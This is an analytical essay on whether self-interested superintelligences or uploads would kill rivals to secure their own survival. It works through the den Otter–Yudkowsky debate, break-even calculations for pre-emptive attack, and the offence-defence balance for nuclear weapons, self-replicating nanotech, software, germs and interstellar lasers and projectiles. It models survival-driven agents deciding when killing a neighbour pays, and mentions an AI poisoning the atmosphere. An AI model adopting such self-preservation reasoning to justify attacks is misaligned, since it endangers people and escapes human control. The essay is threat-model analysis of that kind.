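A year later, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the debate in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. He proposed that den Otter support an AI overseer, then called the Sysop, which would let people upload but stop them from harming one another. He gave the overseer at least a 30 per cent chance of working, and each person at most a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving by uploading without one.

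When asked where these numbers came from, Yudkowsky said he had made up the 30 per cent, though he later defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He based the 0.1 per cent on symmetry. If a thousand people upload and exactly one can survive, the average chance is one in a thousand. Den Otter replied that the group would probably be much smaller. With ten people the average would be 10 per cent, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range for the overseer, but Yudkowsky thought a smaller group would be less likely to obtain the technology.

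The symmetry argument gives a thousand equals good reason to look for another plan before anyone pulls ahead. It gives much less reason for restraint to someone who already has a large lead, because their chance is better than one in a thousand. Den Otter objected to anyone else having a head start and proposed that the whole project team become superintelligent at the same pace.

Den Otter had already suggested mutual assured destruction, the threat that an attack would destroy both sides, as an alternative to the overseer, but admitted that it was not very stable. In the post of 24 March 2000, den Otter conceded that a fight to the death among superintelligences "isn't likely". Den Otter argued that they would prefer a compromise to a battle with such bad odds, and that if mutual deterrence could work for irrational humans, it should work for highly rational minds. Den Otter therefore raised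 the estimate of the uploads' chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to between 10 and 70 per cent.

Nearly all of that chance comes from the deal. If the deal holds with probability q and everyone then lives, and otherwise one person in a thousand survives the fight, each person's chance is q + (1 − q)/1000. For this to reach 30 per cent, q must itself be 29.9 per cent. Yudkowsky did not object much to den Otter's range for the chance that mutual deterrence would be stable once everyone was superintelligent, though he preferred 20 to 40 per cent. He doubted that they could reach that stage, because everyone would have to advance in step, with nobody able to strike first at any point.

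The concession fits the rest of den Otter's argument, in which equals who can destroy each other should hold back, but an agent that can "safely eliminate all competition" no longer has a reason to. Den Otter's case for killing therefore depends on how safe an attack has to be.

### How safe is safe enough?

In the earlier example, the neighbour had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing the agent each year, and a long life made a 5 per cent risk of dying in the attack worth taking. Much worse odds can be worth taking too. The chance of surviving this neighbour for T years is 0.999ᵀ, which falls to one half after about 693 years. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack, and that if it survives, the danger is gone for good. An agent that cares about the next 100 years should leave the neighbour alone, because waiting gives it a 90 per cent chance of survival. An agent that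 cares about the next 2,000 years should attack, because waiting gives it only a 14 per cent chance.

If the yearly risk is r and the agent survives the attack with probability p, the attack is better over any period longer than about ln(1/p)/r years. These are the approximate break-even periods:

| Chance of surviving the attack | Yearly risk from the neighbour 1% | Yearly risk 0.1% | Yearly risk 0.01% |
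|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 105 years | 1,050 years |
| 50% | 69 years | 693 years | 6,930 years |
| 10% | 230 years | 2,300 years | 23,000 years |

On these assumptions, an immortal agent that wants to be alive in the far future should accept even a 10 per cent chance of surviving the attack. But the assumptions are strong, and fairly ordinary changes to them can reverse the result.

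The yearly risk may not stay constant. Yudkowsky told den Otter that an overseer that did not kill people in the first few hours would be safe for ever, because there are only finitely many chances for things to go wrong. Den Otter answered that the longer one exists, the more opportunities there are for something to go wrong, and called this pretty much a mathematical certainty. The same question arises with a neighbour. If the yearly risk from the neighbour starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the agent has an 82 per cent chance of surviving it for ever. An attack that gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of survival is then worse than not attacking, over any period.

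There may also be less drastic ways to reduce the risk. McCluskey suggested hindering the neighbour's research, and den Otter thought it wise to put as much distance and as many defences as possible between oneself and a potential enemy. If distance cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent, an attack with even odds of survival improves the agent's chances only over periods longer than about 6,930 years. Any constant risk will still justify the attack over a long enough period, but the agent has thousands of years to find a better option.

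Killing one neighbour can make enemies of the others. If their response adds 0.05 per cent to the attacker's yearly risk, the break-even period doubles to about 1,386 years. If it adds 0.1 per cent, the attacker is in as much danger as before, despite having risked its life in the attack. McCluskey also noted that a superintelligence has no quick way to rule out distant civilisations that might punish it.

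A neighbour may protect the agent as well as threaten it. If the neighbour poses a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent but reduces the agent's other risks from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent, the agent faces a total risk of 0.2 per cent a year with the neighbour alive and 0.3 per cent without it. Killing the neighbour would then be a mistake even if the attack carried no risk.

An agent's own backups make it safer whether or not it attacks, so they need not make it more peaceful. Den Otter wrote that in the singularity "there are no backups and no second chances". Suppose instead that the agent has a backup it counts as itself, which saves it nine times out of ten, however its main body dies. The yearly risk of being killed by its neighbour falls to 0.01 per cent, but the risk of dying in the attack also falls, from 50 to 5 per cent, and the break-even period shrinks from 693 to about 513 years. Its backups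 discourage it from attacking if they protect it better from its neighbour's ordinary hostility than from an all-out war. The neighbour's backups clearly discourage attack, because a neighbour that survives is still dangerous and now has a grievance.

Even if attacking now is better than never attacking, attacking later may be better still. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of dying each year has about a 90 per cent chance of living through a century. If it expects its chance of surviving its own attack to rise from 50 to 80 per cent in that time, it should wait, because its overall chance of survival is then about 72 per cent. Even a single year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the attack from 50 to just over 50.05 per cent. An agent therefore has a reason to be patient if its lead is growing and to hurry if its lead is shrinking.

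The answer also depends on whether the agent wants to be alive at some distant date, as assumed so far, or to live for as many years as possible. Dangers that do not come from the neighbour make no difference to the first goal, because they reduce the agent's chance of survival by the same proportion whether it attacks or waits. They can change the choice of an agent that wants as many years as possible. Suppose that other dangers bring a risk of 1 per cent a year. The agent can expect about 91 years if it leaves the neighbour alone and 50 if it attacks with an even chance of surviving. If other dangers bring only 0.01 per cent, it can expect about 909 years by waiting and 5,000 by attacking. For this agent, an attack that it survives half the time is worthwhile only if the neighbour is more dangerous than all other dangers combined. Den Otter's argument is therefore strongest for a mind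 that has already dealt with accidents, disease and asteroids.

### Fear compared with greed

Den Otter told Yudkowsky that the issue was controlling threats more than greed, and Yudkowsky agreed that differences in resources were too small to matter. Yudkowsky had argued that a thousand times as much mass does not bring a thousand times as much fun. When he asked den Otter to choose between a guaranteed one six-billionth of the Solar System's mass and a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it, den Otter took the guaranteed share but called the odds unrealistic.

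An agent that wants resources may be willing to share them. Suppose that its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it owns. Half of the Solar System is then worth about 71 per cent as much to it as the whole, so it should fight for the other half only if its chance of winning is above 71 per cent. Its neighbour can also pay it not to fight. An agent that cares only about survival would not accept wealth as compensation for a danger to its life, although it might accept wealth that made it safer.

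An agent that wants resources is more dangerous to a weak neighbour with valuable property, while an agent that wants only to survive is more dangerous to a strong neighbour with nothing worth taking. Den Otter's exception for beings certain to remain insignificant fits this pattern. People who could never build a rival mind might be fairly safe from a superintelligence that wanted only to survive, but one that wanted resources might kill them for the matter in their planet. People who could build a rival would be in danger from either kind.

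The difference narrows if having more resources makes an agent safer. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky argued that a mind can want to survive, or even to be superior, without monopolising resources. Den Otter replied that more control over one's surroundings improves the chance of survival, and that a fully rational mind would not like loose ends. More matter does allow thicker armour, more sensors and larger stores of energy, but the benefit shrinks as the agent grows. If taking another planet would cut an agent's yearly risk of death from 0.0002 to 0.0001 per cent, and fighting for it carried a 1 per cent risk of death, the lower yearly risk would take about 10,000 years to make up for the risk of the fight. An agent that wanted only to survive and was already very safe would usually do better to look for an empty planet.

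## Would advanced technology favour killing or protection?

In November 1999, in a mailing-list thread about receiving messages from superintelligences, Yudkowsky wrote that attack was easier than defence at the time, because nobody could stop a massed nuclear attack, and that nanotechnology would widen the gap. In software, defence seemed to him to be getting easier, and he could not picture superintelligences worrying about Trojan horses. He also suggested that defence might be easier under the ultimate laws of physics, because "once you have total control over local space" no outside force can take it away.

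These claims can all be true, because they concern different weapons and different dates. Together they suggest that agents sharing a planet would go through a dangerous period and, if they survived it, be safer afterwards. But Yudkowsky gave hardly any reasons for the claims, and some are more plausible than others.

### Bombs, armour and rock

Whether killing is easier than protection depends less on the number of ways to kill someone than on how the resources needed to deliver a lethal amount of energy or poison compare with those needed to keep it out. The simplest argument that killing will always be easier is that there are more ways to break a thing than to keep it working. A human body works only within narrow limits of temperature, pressure and oxygen, and an attacker needs to push just one of these too far, while the defender has to keep them all in range. But one defence can stop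 several kinds of attack. Ten metres of rock, for example, will stop bullets, fire and shrapnel.

Completely fissioning a kilogram of plutonium releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules. Vaporising a kilogram of carbon, which takes more heat than almost any other material, needs about 6 × 10⁷. In principle, then, one kilogram of plutonium could vaporise about 1,300 tonnes of the best armour. Better materials can't close this million-fold gap, because chemical bonds hold all armour together and can absorb far less energy than nuclear reactions release. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, says that no material structure can survive the fireball of a nuclear explosion. Strong walls therefore couldn't provide Yudkowsky's "total control", which would require stopping the weapon before it arrived.

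The other option is to avoid being near the explosion. Gubrud describes deep tunnels with sealed air supplies and room for a whole population, dug by machines that advanced factories could build in days. Suppose a warhead must explode within 500 metres of such a shelter to destroy it. Each warhead would then cover about 0.8 square kilometres, and an attacker would need roughly 640,000 of them to cover a country the size of Spain. That is about five times as many nuclear explosives as the world had built by the time Gubrud was writing.

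This protection could fail if attackers had far more weapons or could find the shelters. Gubrud thought the same factories could build nuclear weapons by the millions. An attacker who knew where the shelters were wouldn't have to bomb the whole country, and Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide a large submarine.

He still doubted that such an attacker would succeed easily. He wrote that "it is easy to kill", but hard to do it with impunity when the enemy is numerous and well armed. He thought that people who imagine future weapons tend to assume that everything will work at the first attempt, that the enemy has no similar weapons, and that the enemy will not attack their own side's weak points. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 encouraged these assumptions, although Iraq was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology and without allies.

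An agent that cares only about its own survival gains nothing from a killing that gets it killed in return. Nuclear weapons have already made killing easy, so attack already beats defence for anyone in a city. But such an agent has reason to kill first only if it would survive the attack, and the ease of destruction does not ensure that by itself.

### Machines that build machines

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004), estimated how fast they might multiply. He assumed that each machine contained a billion atoms and could place a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in a thousand seconds. Since every copy would also make copies, the total would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into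 about 69 billion.

If the atoms are mostly carbon, those 69 billion machines weigh little more than a milligram. If they kept multiplying at the same rate, they would weigh a kilogram fifteen and a half hours from the start and a thousand tonnes after twenty-one hours. A defender would have only a speck to deal with in the first half-day, but may have lost if they don't notice the machines until that evening.

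The outcome therefore depends on how soon the defender detects the swarm and what defences it already has nearby. Suppose the defender keeps a tonne of defensive machines permanently on guard. They would outweigh the swarm for the first eighteen hours. But if they were spread evenly over the Earth's surface, there would be only about two milligrams of them per square kilometre, and the swarm would outweigh those in its own square kilometre after about ten hours. Defence looks possible on these numbers, but the defender has to build it everywhere in advance, while the attacker needs to build only one machine.

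Drexler warned, in a passage Freitas and Merkle also quote, that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. But the doubling time he gave was for a machine floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A swarm in the open has to find its own materials and energy, and Gubrud expected early versions to need vats and special ingredients. A defender with well-supplied factories could then multiply its machines faster than such a swarm could copy itself, but it would lose this advantage if the attacker had factories too.

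Gubrud worried more about factories than about runaway swarms. If two states can both double their weapons every fifteen minutes, the one that starts two and a half hours late is ten doublings behind, which leaves it outnumbered by about a thousand to one. The gap closes once both run out of matter and energy, which he thought might take as little as a few hours. But he also thought that a lead of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. In that case, attack would be decisive for a few hours, even though both sides' weapons cost the same and work equally well.

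Gubrud expected striking first to give an advantage, even between equal sides, where their machines are mingled at sea or in orbit. The attacker can order a strike everywhere at the same moment, while the victim's warning travels no faster than light. The closer together the machines are, the less time the victim has to respond.

### When both sides have more of everything

Self-copying factories would give both attackers and defenders far more to fight with. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that when both sides grow in proportion, the growth usually benefits the attacker at first and the defender later.

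Their model of an invasion has a border with ten places where an army could cross. Each crossing fits at most 1,000 soldiers before they get in one another's way. Defenders fight from behind cover, so each one cancels out two attackers. The defending side doesn't know where the attack will come, so it does best to spread its troops evenly, while the attacking side does best to fill as many crossings as it can. The number of attackers who get through at a crossing is the number sent there minus twice the number of defenders there, or zero if that is negative.

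| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings the attacker fills | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When armies are small, the defender has few soldiers at each crossing, and the attacker can concentrate its forces. As the armies grow, the defender can post more soldiers at every crossing. Once it has 500 at each, no attacking army can get through, however large, because only 1,000 attackers fit at any one crossing. The number of attackers needed rises steeply before that point. To get 1,000 soldiers through, an attacker needs 1,800 against 2,000 defenders, 5,000 against 4,000, and 10,000 against 4,500.

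The model leaves out reinforcements, treats all crossings as alike and assumes that the defender can't guess where the attack will come. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not remove the pattern, and a 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produced it too. The Normandy landings also fit the pattern. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, which forced the Germans to guard many beaches thinly. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have held every plausible beach.

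In this model, the defender is protected by a limit on how much force an attacker can crowd into one place. That limit is much less reliable when the aim is to kill, because a warhead packs the destructive power of an army into something smaller than a car. An attacker with better warheads can keep concentrating its force long after an attacker with more soldiers has run out of space.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. First, fully covering a point must stop the attack at that point. Second, a defender with enough money must be able to cover every point fully. Third, a defender with less money must leave gaps that the attacker is likely to find. Fourth, the attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, but do real harm if it gets through at any of them.

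Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe take the example of a warship defending itself with interceptors, and use a standard model in which

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile which gets past the interceptors hits the ship. If P is 90 per cent, Q is 100 per cent, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, one missile in a hundred gets through. An attack by 100 missiles therefore produces one hit, and an attack by 10,000 produces a hundred. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can launch interceptors so densely that no missile gets past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would start hitting one another.

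The defender can improve its prospects by raising the ratio above two to one. Four interceptors per missile would bring the 10,000-missile attack back to one expected hit. The attacker has then multiplied its missiles by 100 and the defender its interceptors by 200, which is expensive but not absurd. This works only if the interceptors fail independently, and a decoy that fools one may fool all four.

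Drone swarms might suit defenders better than missiles do. Defensive drones could hover in place, coordinate closely and fight several attackers one after another, so a complete screen against an attack is easier to imagine. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this outcome plausible but far from certain, and even if it happens, they expect growing swarms to help attackers first.

### Software: searching for flaws and proving there are none

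Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software follows the same pattern as their model of invasion. A system contains a fixed number of flaws, N, and both sides search for them at random. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker can use about x(N − x)/N of them. In a system with 100 flaws, that comes to 9 when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, 9 when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100.

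The last few flaws matter a great deal to a mind that a single intrusion could erase. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has about one it can use. If the system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker has about 99. Intrusions could therefore become much rarer long before such a mind was safe. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. However, attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it can repair the ones it finds.

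Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security, argues that AI often favours attackers, partly because of "patch lag", the delay in fixing known flaws. Power grids and water systems may run with such flaws for years or even decades, because some can't stop for repairs and others depend on software from companies that no longer exist.

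This is a fair description of present infrastructure, but it applies poorly to a singularity. Budgets, habits and old contracts delay patches today. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that frequently updated software such as Chrome suffers much less from this delay. A mind that runs on its own software, cares only about survival and thinks far faster than people would be very unlikely to leave a known vulnerability unpatched for ten years.

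In present systems, AI is making delays in patching more dangerous. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, looking ahead to 2027, forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without current security fixes. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reported in *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* that the agency had issued a further warning in May 2026. AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws so much, the agency said, that a "patch wave" might follow, with many fixes arriving at once. Faster discovery helps attackers on the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. The fixes would move defenders further along it, but only those who installed them promptly.

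Defenders may have alternatives to searching software for flaws one at a time. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, discusses the computer scientist Nick Szabo's hope that ordinary software could be made as secure as a good cipher. Szabo argued that it would then not matter how intelligent a hostile program was or what goals it had.

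Ciphers show how lopsided a contest can be in the defender's favour. Each extra binary digit in a secret key costs the defender almost nothing and doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try. A key of 128 digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to get through the list, and a defender who found this too risky could double the length of the key. No weapon discussed so far gives the attacker an advantage anywhere near as large. (Szabo's claim depends on the existence of mathematical functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Most experts believe in them, and a clever shortcut would ruin any particular cipher that turned out not to use one.)

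Dai had once shared Szabo's hope but had given it up. He wrote that the economics seemed very unfavourable to defence in every field of security except cryptography, and that even programs designed for security had contained serious holes. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2012.

It has since become less convincing because of progress in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has some stated property. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find them one by one. In the terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it covers every point at once. The difficulty was always the labour. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the company Galois, which sells this kind of work, argues that AI can now do the hardest part of it, so security might no longer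 depend on a race to patch. As evidence, Galois cites AI systems that have helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and have turned prize-winning modern proofs into a form a computer can check.

Large programs are still hard to verify formally. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as the safer choices for this method, and recommends other measures that can be applied to larger programs sooner. A proof also covers only the properties it states, so a program proven free of memory errors can still reveal secrets in response to certain requests.

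Better proofs don't answer Dai's second objection. A hostile mind could use a convincing but wrong argument to persuade the owner of an impregnable fortress to give up their goals. Dai asked whether that owner would really have kept their property. For a survival-only agent, the equivalent danger is an argument that leads it to switch itself off, or to let in something that will do so. Nobody knows how to prove that a mind is safe from bad arguments, or even exactly what such a proof would have to show.

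Laws can handicap defenders too. A company under attack is not legally allowed to break into the computer the attack is coming from, whereas its attacker can spread to any machine it can enter. But the company has lawful access to money, staff and the police, which the attacker may lack. Agents with no common authority over them have neither these legal limits nor these advantages, so this argument applies more to the years before a singularity than to the world afterwards.

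Yudkowsky's guess about software looks better now than it did when Dai was writing. But a mind made of software may still not be safe, because it runs on a physical machine, and an attacker that can't get in through the code can bomb the building that houses it.

### Germs

Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have a strong advantage in biology, because a germ can spread across the world while researchers are working on a cure. Many viruses still have no cure. They also report that in early 2025 some AI systems without safeguards outperformed experts on numerous virology tests. These results suggest that a lack of expertise is becoming less of an obstacle, though an attacker would still have to make the germ and release it.

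Vaccines are a poor defence against an attacker who can keep inventing new viruses. Chris Said, commenting on Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), pointed out that if malicious people could easily make them, everyone might need hundreds of vaccines, and that the immune system limits how broadly any one vaccine can work. He thought society would have to rely instead on isolation or sterilising the air with ultraviolet light.

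He found both unappealing, but a filter or a lamp, unlike a vaccine, doesn't have to be matched to a particular germ. There may be no end to the germs that somebody could design, but they would all have to enter the body by one of a few routes. High-grade air filters remove at least 99.97 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch. Two in a row would let through about one such particle in eleven million, if they fail independently. This comes much closer than any vaccination programme could to protecting people against every germ an attacker might choose.

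Filters could keep most people alive through an outbreak if they were installed before the germ arrived, but people would have to live behind them, and few societies have yet been willing to pay for them. Said also worried that constant ultraviolet light might cause immune problems or leave people more vulnerable to whatever got through. Filters would not protect crops or forests.

Gubrud was unimpressed by engineered germs for different reasons. He thought a germ designed to kill people with particular genes was possible, but dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. The last point justifies leaving biology out of the comparison only if every powerful agent is a machine.

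### What the history of war can show

All these estimates rest on weapons and defences that are partly imaginary. Looking at past changes in technology, Tabarrok argues that the balance between offence and defence has hardly moved. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have neither vanished nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a visible rise in biological attacks. He also graphs deaths in war per head of world population between 1400 and 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though people fought with swords and horses in 1640 and with tanks and aircraft in 1940.

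O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths do not measure the offence-defence balance. Wars may be more frequent when attack has the advantage, but they can last longer and kill more people when defence does, as the First World War did. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99 per cent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 per cent. That is decent evidence that conquest has become easier over the very long run. But a weapon can make killing easier without making conquest easier, as nuclear weapons do, so neither land nor deaths measure what matters to an agent that cares only about survival.

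O'Keefe observes that no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in each later century did. A reader replied that wars may simply have become larger and more synchronised. By this reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the country's people, but it barely raised the worldwide death rate because the rest of the world was not involved. O'Keefe accepted the point, which weakens the trend a good deal.

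A graph of past deaths also leaves out weapons that people could have built but did not. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, replying to Tabarrok, gave the example of the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a "backyard bomb", a nuclear device so large that its owner would never have to move it. Gwern sees no serious scientific doubt that bombs of many gigatons are possible. Nobody has wanted one, because its owner would suffer the effects too. But perhaps ten governments have ever been able to consider building one, too few to conclude that nobody ever will.

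Tabarrok's explanation for the stability is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it takes, and hackers need secure computers, so a technology that helps attack at the expense of defence, or the reverse, both helps and hurts everybody. This explanation works well for rival states, but Dai pointed out in a comment that it fails for somebody who wants to destroy the world and is not defending anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about inventions that would give many people the power to do such damage.

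O'Keefe adds a case closer to a war between survival-only agents, in which an AI that needs neither air nor human labour makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed living space, and most would probably die anyway, while the AI would need little protection from its own weapon. Tabarrok's explanation assumes that the same things can kill both sides. That was true of every war in his graph, but there is no reason to expect it of a war between different kinds of mind.

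New weapons also often disappoint their inventors because defenders respond. If a cheap drone can sink an aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner will buy any protection that costs less than losing the ship. Predictions of disaster tend to assume that the weapon will improve but the target's defences won't. A survival-only agent should respond even more strongly than a navy, because it would give up all its wealth to stay alive.

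A defender's wealth is finite, though. Suppose that an invention makes every dollar spent on attack a hundred times as effective. In the contest success function set out earlier, a defender restores its old odds by spending a hundred times as much on defence. An agent that was spending 0.1 per cent of its resources could do this by raising its spending to 10 per cent, but one that was spending 5 per cent would need five times its total resources. Better defensive technology could reduce the spending required, but only if someone invents it while the defender is still alive.

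Faster technology helps the attacker when some part of the defence can't speed up. One of Tabarrok's readers gave the example of people who have to approve each defensive move. If an attack takes thirty minutes to arrive and approval takes ten, the defender has time to react. If both sides' machines become ten times as fast but approval still takes ten minutes, the attack lands after three minutes, before anyone has approved a response. Agents that think as fast as their weapons move would avoid this delay, so the problem may be worst while humans and machines share control.

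For an agent that cares only about survival, O'Keefe's most important argument is that a group can be wiped out during a brief period when attack has the advantage, even if the balance between offence and defence is stable on average. So even if Tabarrok is right about the balance over centuries, an agent that wants to live for ever has to survive every short period, including one in which its neighbour's factories are ten doublings ahead.

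### Weapons that nobody has invented yet

Defenders can't prepare for a weapon they haven't imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues list some possible inventions that would upset the nuclear balance, such as a method of making the oceans transparent so that submarines can't hide, and add that others are "unknown unknowns". They expect a superintelligence to speed up all military invention at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe model what happens when both sides spend more in an existing kind of conflict, but they also say that technology can change how a conflict works or create a new kind. In their terms, an unforeseen weapon amounts to another crossing on the border, so a defender who has just covered ten crossings is vulnerable again if a rival discovers an eleventh.

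Surprise can help defenders too, though it usually helps attackers more. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a missile shield that would eliminate an enemy's ability to strike back, and an agent that built one in secret would be much safer than its neighbours believed. But a secret defence protects only its owner, and only against the threats it was built for, while a new weapon, used once, may destroy a rival that had prepared for everything else.

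The attacker has this advantage only while new weapons are still being invented. If technology eventually reaches the limits of physics, the list of possible weapons stops growing, and a defender can prepare for each one. This argument supports Yudkowsky's remark about ultimate physical law better than an appeal to strong walls does. It also implies that the years of fastest invention, which are the years of a singularity, are the most dangerous.

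Knowing about every possible weapon would not guarantee a defence against it. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than it takes to break chemical bonds, and no technology will change that, so a body made of ordinary matter will always be easy to destroy once the weapon reaches it. Defenders with mature technology would have to intercept the weapon, hide from it, or keep copies of themselves in enough places that no attack reaches them all. All three are hard on Earth, because light crosses its diameter in about 0.04 seconds, a missile can reach any point on it in well under an hour, and self-replicating sensors would leave few places to hide. Distance may protect agents much better if they live around different stars.

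On a shared planet, killing by physical attack is probably easier than protecting against it, and will probably remain so. Good defences for software and against germs do not change this much, because an attacker can choose the method its victim is worst at stopping. The evidence that an attacker could kill safely is far weaker. To do so, it would need a lead in a fast build-up, a way to find every hidden shelter and copy, or a weapon its victim has never heard of. It would also have to be confident that its rival did not have something similar.

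## Attack and defence between stars

Distance protects an agent mainly by making its enemy's information old. On Earth, an attacker can see its target almost as it is now, but an attacker in the next galaxy sees its target as it was millions of years ago. Any weapon it launches then takes at least as long again to arrive.

The futurist Anders Sandberg doubts that war becomes steadily less likely as distances grow. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, he called Earth orbit dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast, whereas people on Mars would have months to avoid a missile. But he thought whole solar systems might come within easy reach of one another once travel between stars improves. He expected defence to win on the largest scales.

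In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considers a war between two equally strong civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of all its stars and has invented everything that known physics allows. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and would almost certainly fail to wipe out a defender that had prepared. Some of his figures are wrong, and correcting them makes one of his defences look weaker, but most of his argument still holds.

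### Beams and moving targets

A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so its victim gets no warning. Millidge imagines lasers all over Andromeda, powered by Dyson spheres, which are swarms of collectors that surround a star and catch its light. If the lasers fired together, they might put 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, onto one target. That is enough to blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds. (Millidge gives ten microseconds. Rob Wiblin, who retold the argument in a 2026 talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a few. Both figures are too short.)

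Every beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is

1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the mirror

A 1,000 km mirror focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre on the target galaxy would make a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius, far larger than the few hundred kilometres Millidge thinks mirrors thousands of kilometres wide could achieve. A 300 km spot needs a mirror about 10¹¹ metres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A civilisation that surrounds its stars with collectors could perhaps build one, but it might not need to, because 10³⁵ watts spread over the larger spot would still break up the Earth in about half a day.

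Planets and stars follow predictable paths, so an attacker can hit them from another galaxy. A habitat with an engine is a much harder target. Suppose that a habitat has half a metre of carbon armour and changes its speed by one kilometre a second just after the attacker's last view of it. The attacker doesn't know which way it went, and so has to burn through the armour everywhere the habitat might be:

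| Distance to the habitat | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | How far the habitat may have strayed | Energy needed to cover that area | Time the Sun takes to emit that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-minutes (roughly Earth to Mars) | 20 minutes | 1,200 km | 2.7 × 10²³ J | less than a millisecond |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630 million km | 7.5 × 10³⁴ J | 6 years |
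| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years | 4.7 × 10⁴⁵ J | 390 billion years |

The energy an attacker needs to be sure of killing a habitat grows with the square of the distance, while the habitat's manoeuvre takes the same energy at any range. Between galaxies, even a 10³⁵-watt beam would need about 1,500 years to be sure of killing one habitat, and in Millidge's scenario the defender has billions of them.

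To live this way, the defender would take its stars apart, share out the hydrogen as fuel, and keep its habitats on orbits that change at random. It would treat anything it could not move as expendable. But a mind spread over light years thinks slowly, because its parts have to wait for one another's messages. An agent that cares only about survival should accept this, unless slower thinking lets a rival pull ahead.

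Neighbouring stars are much less safe. Millidge thinks defence keeps only a small advantage at that range, and the table shows why. An attacker might well use six years of one star's output to kill a single dangerous agent. If the agent had copies in a million such habitats, killing them all would take six million years of that output.

### Projectiles that can steer

An attacker can get round the problem of old information by sending a weapon that observes its target and corrects its course as it approaches. Millidge's second weapon is a projectile of this kind, travelling at 90 or 99 per cent of the speed of light. At 90 per cent, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equal to the yield of a 28-megaton bomb or about 1,400 times the energy from fissioning a kilogram of plutonium.

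A defender can see the projectile coming because it travels slower than light. One launched from Andromeda at 0.9 of light speed arrives about 278,000 years after the light of its launch. At 0.99, it arrives about 25,000 years after. But the launch may be hard to pick out among everything else a galaxy-wide civilisation does, and the projectile itself can be cold and dark. A defender who first sees it one light year away has 41 days at 0.9 of light speed, and less than four days at 0.99.

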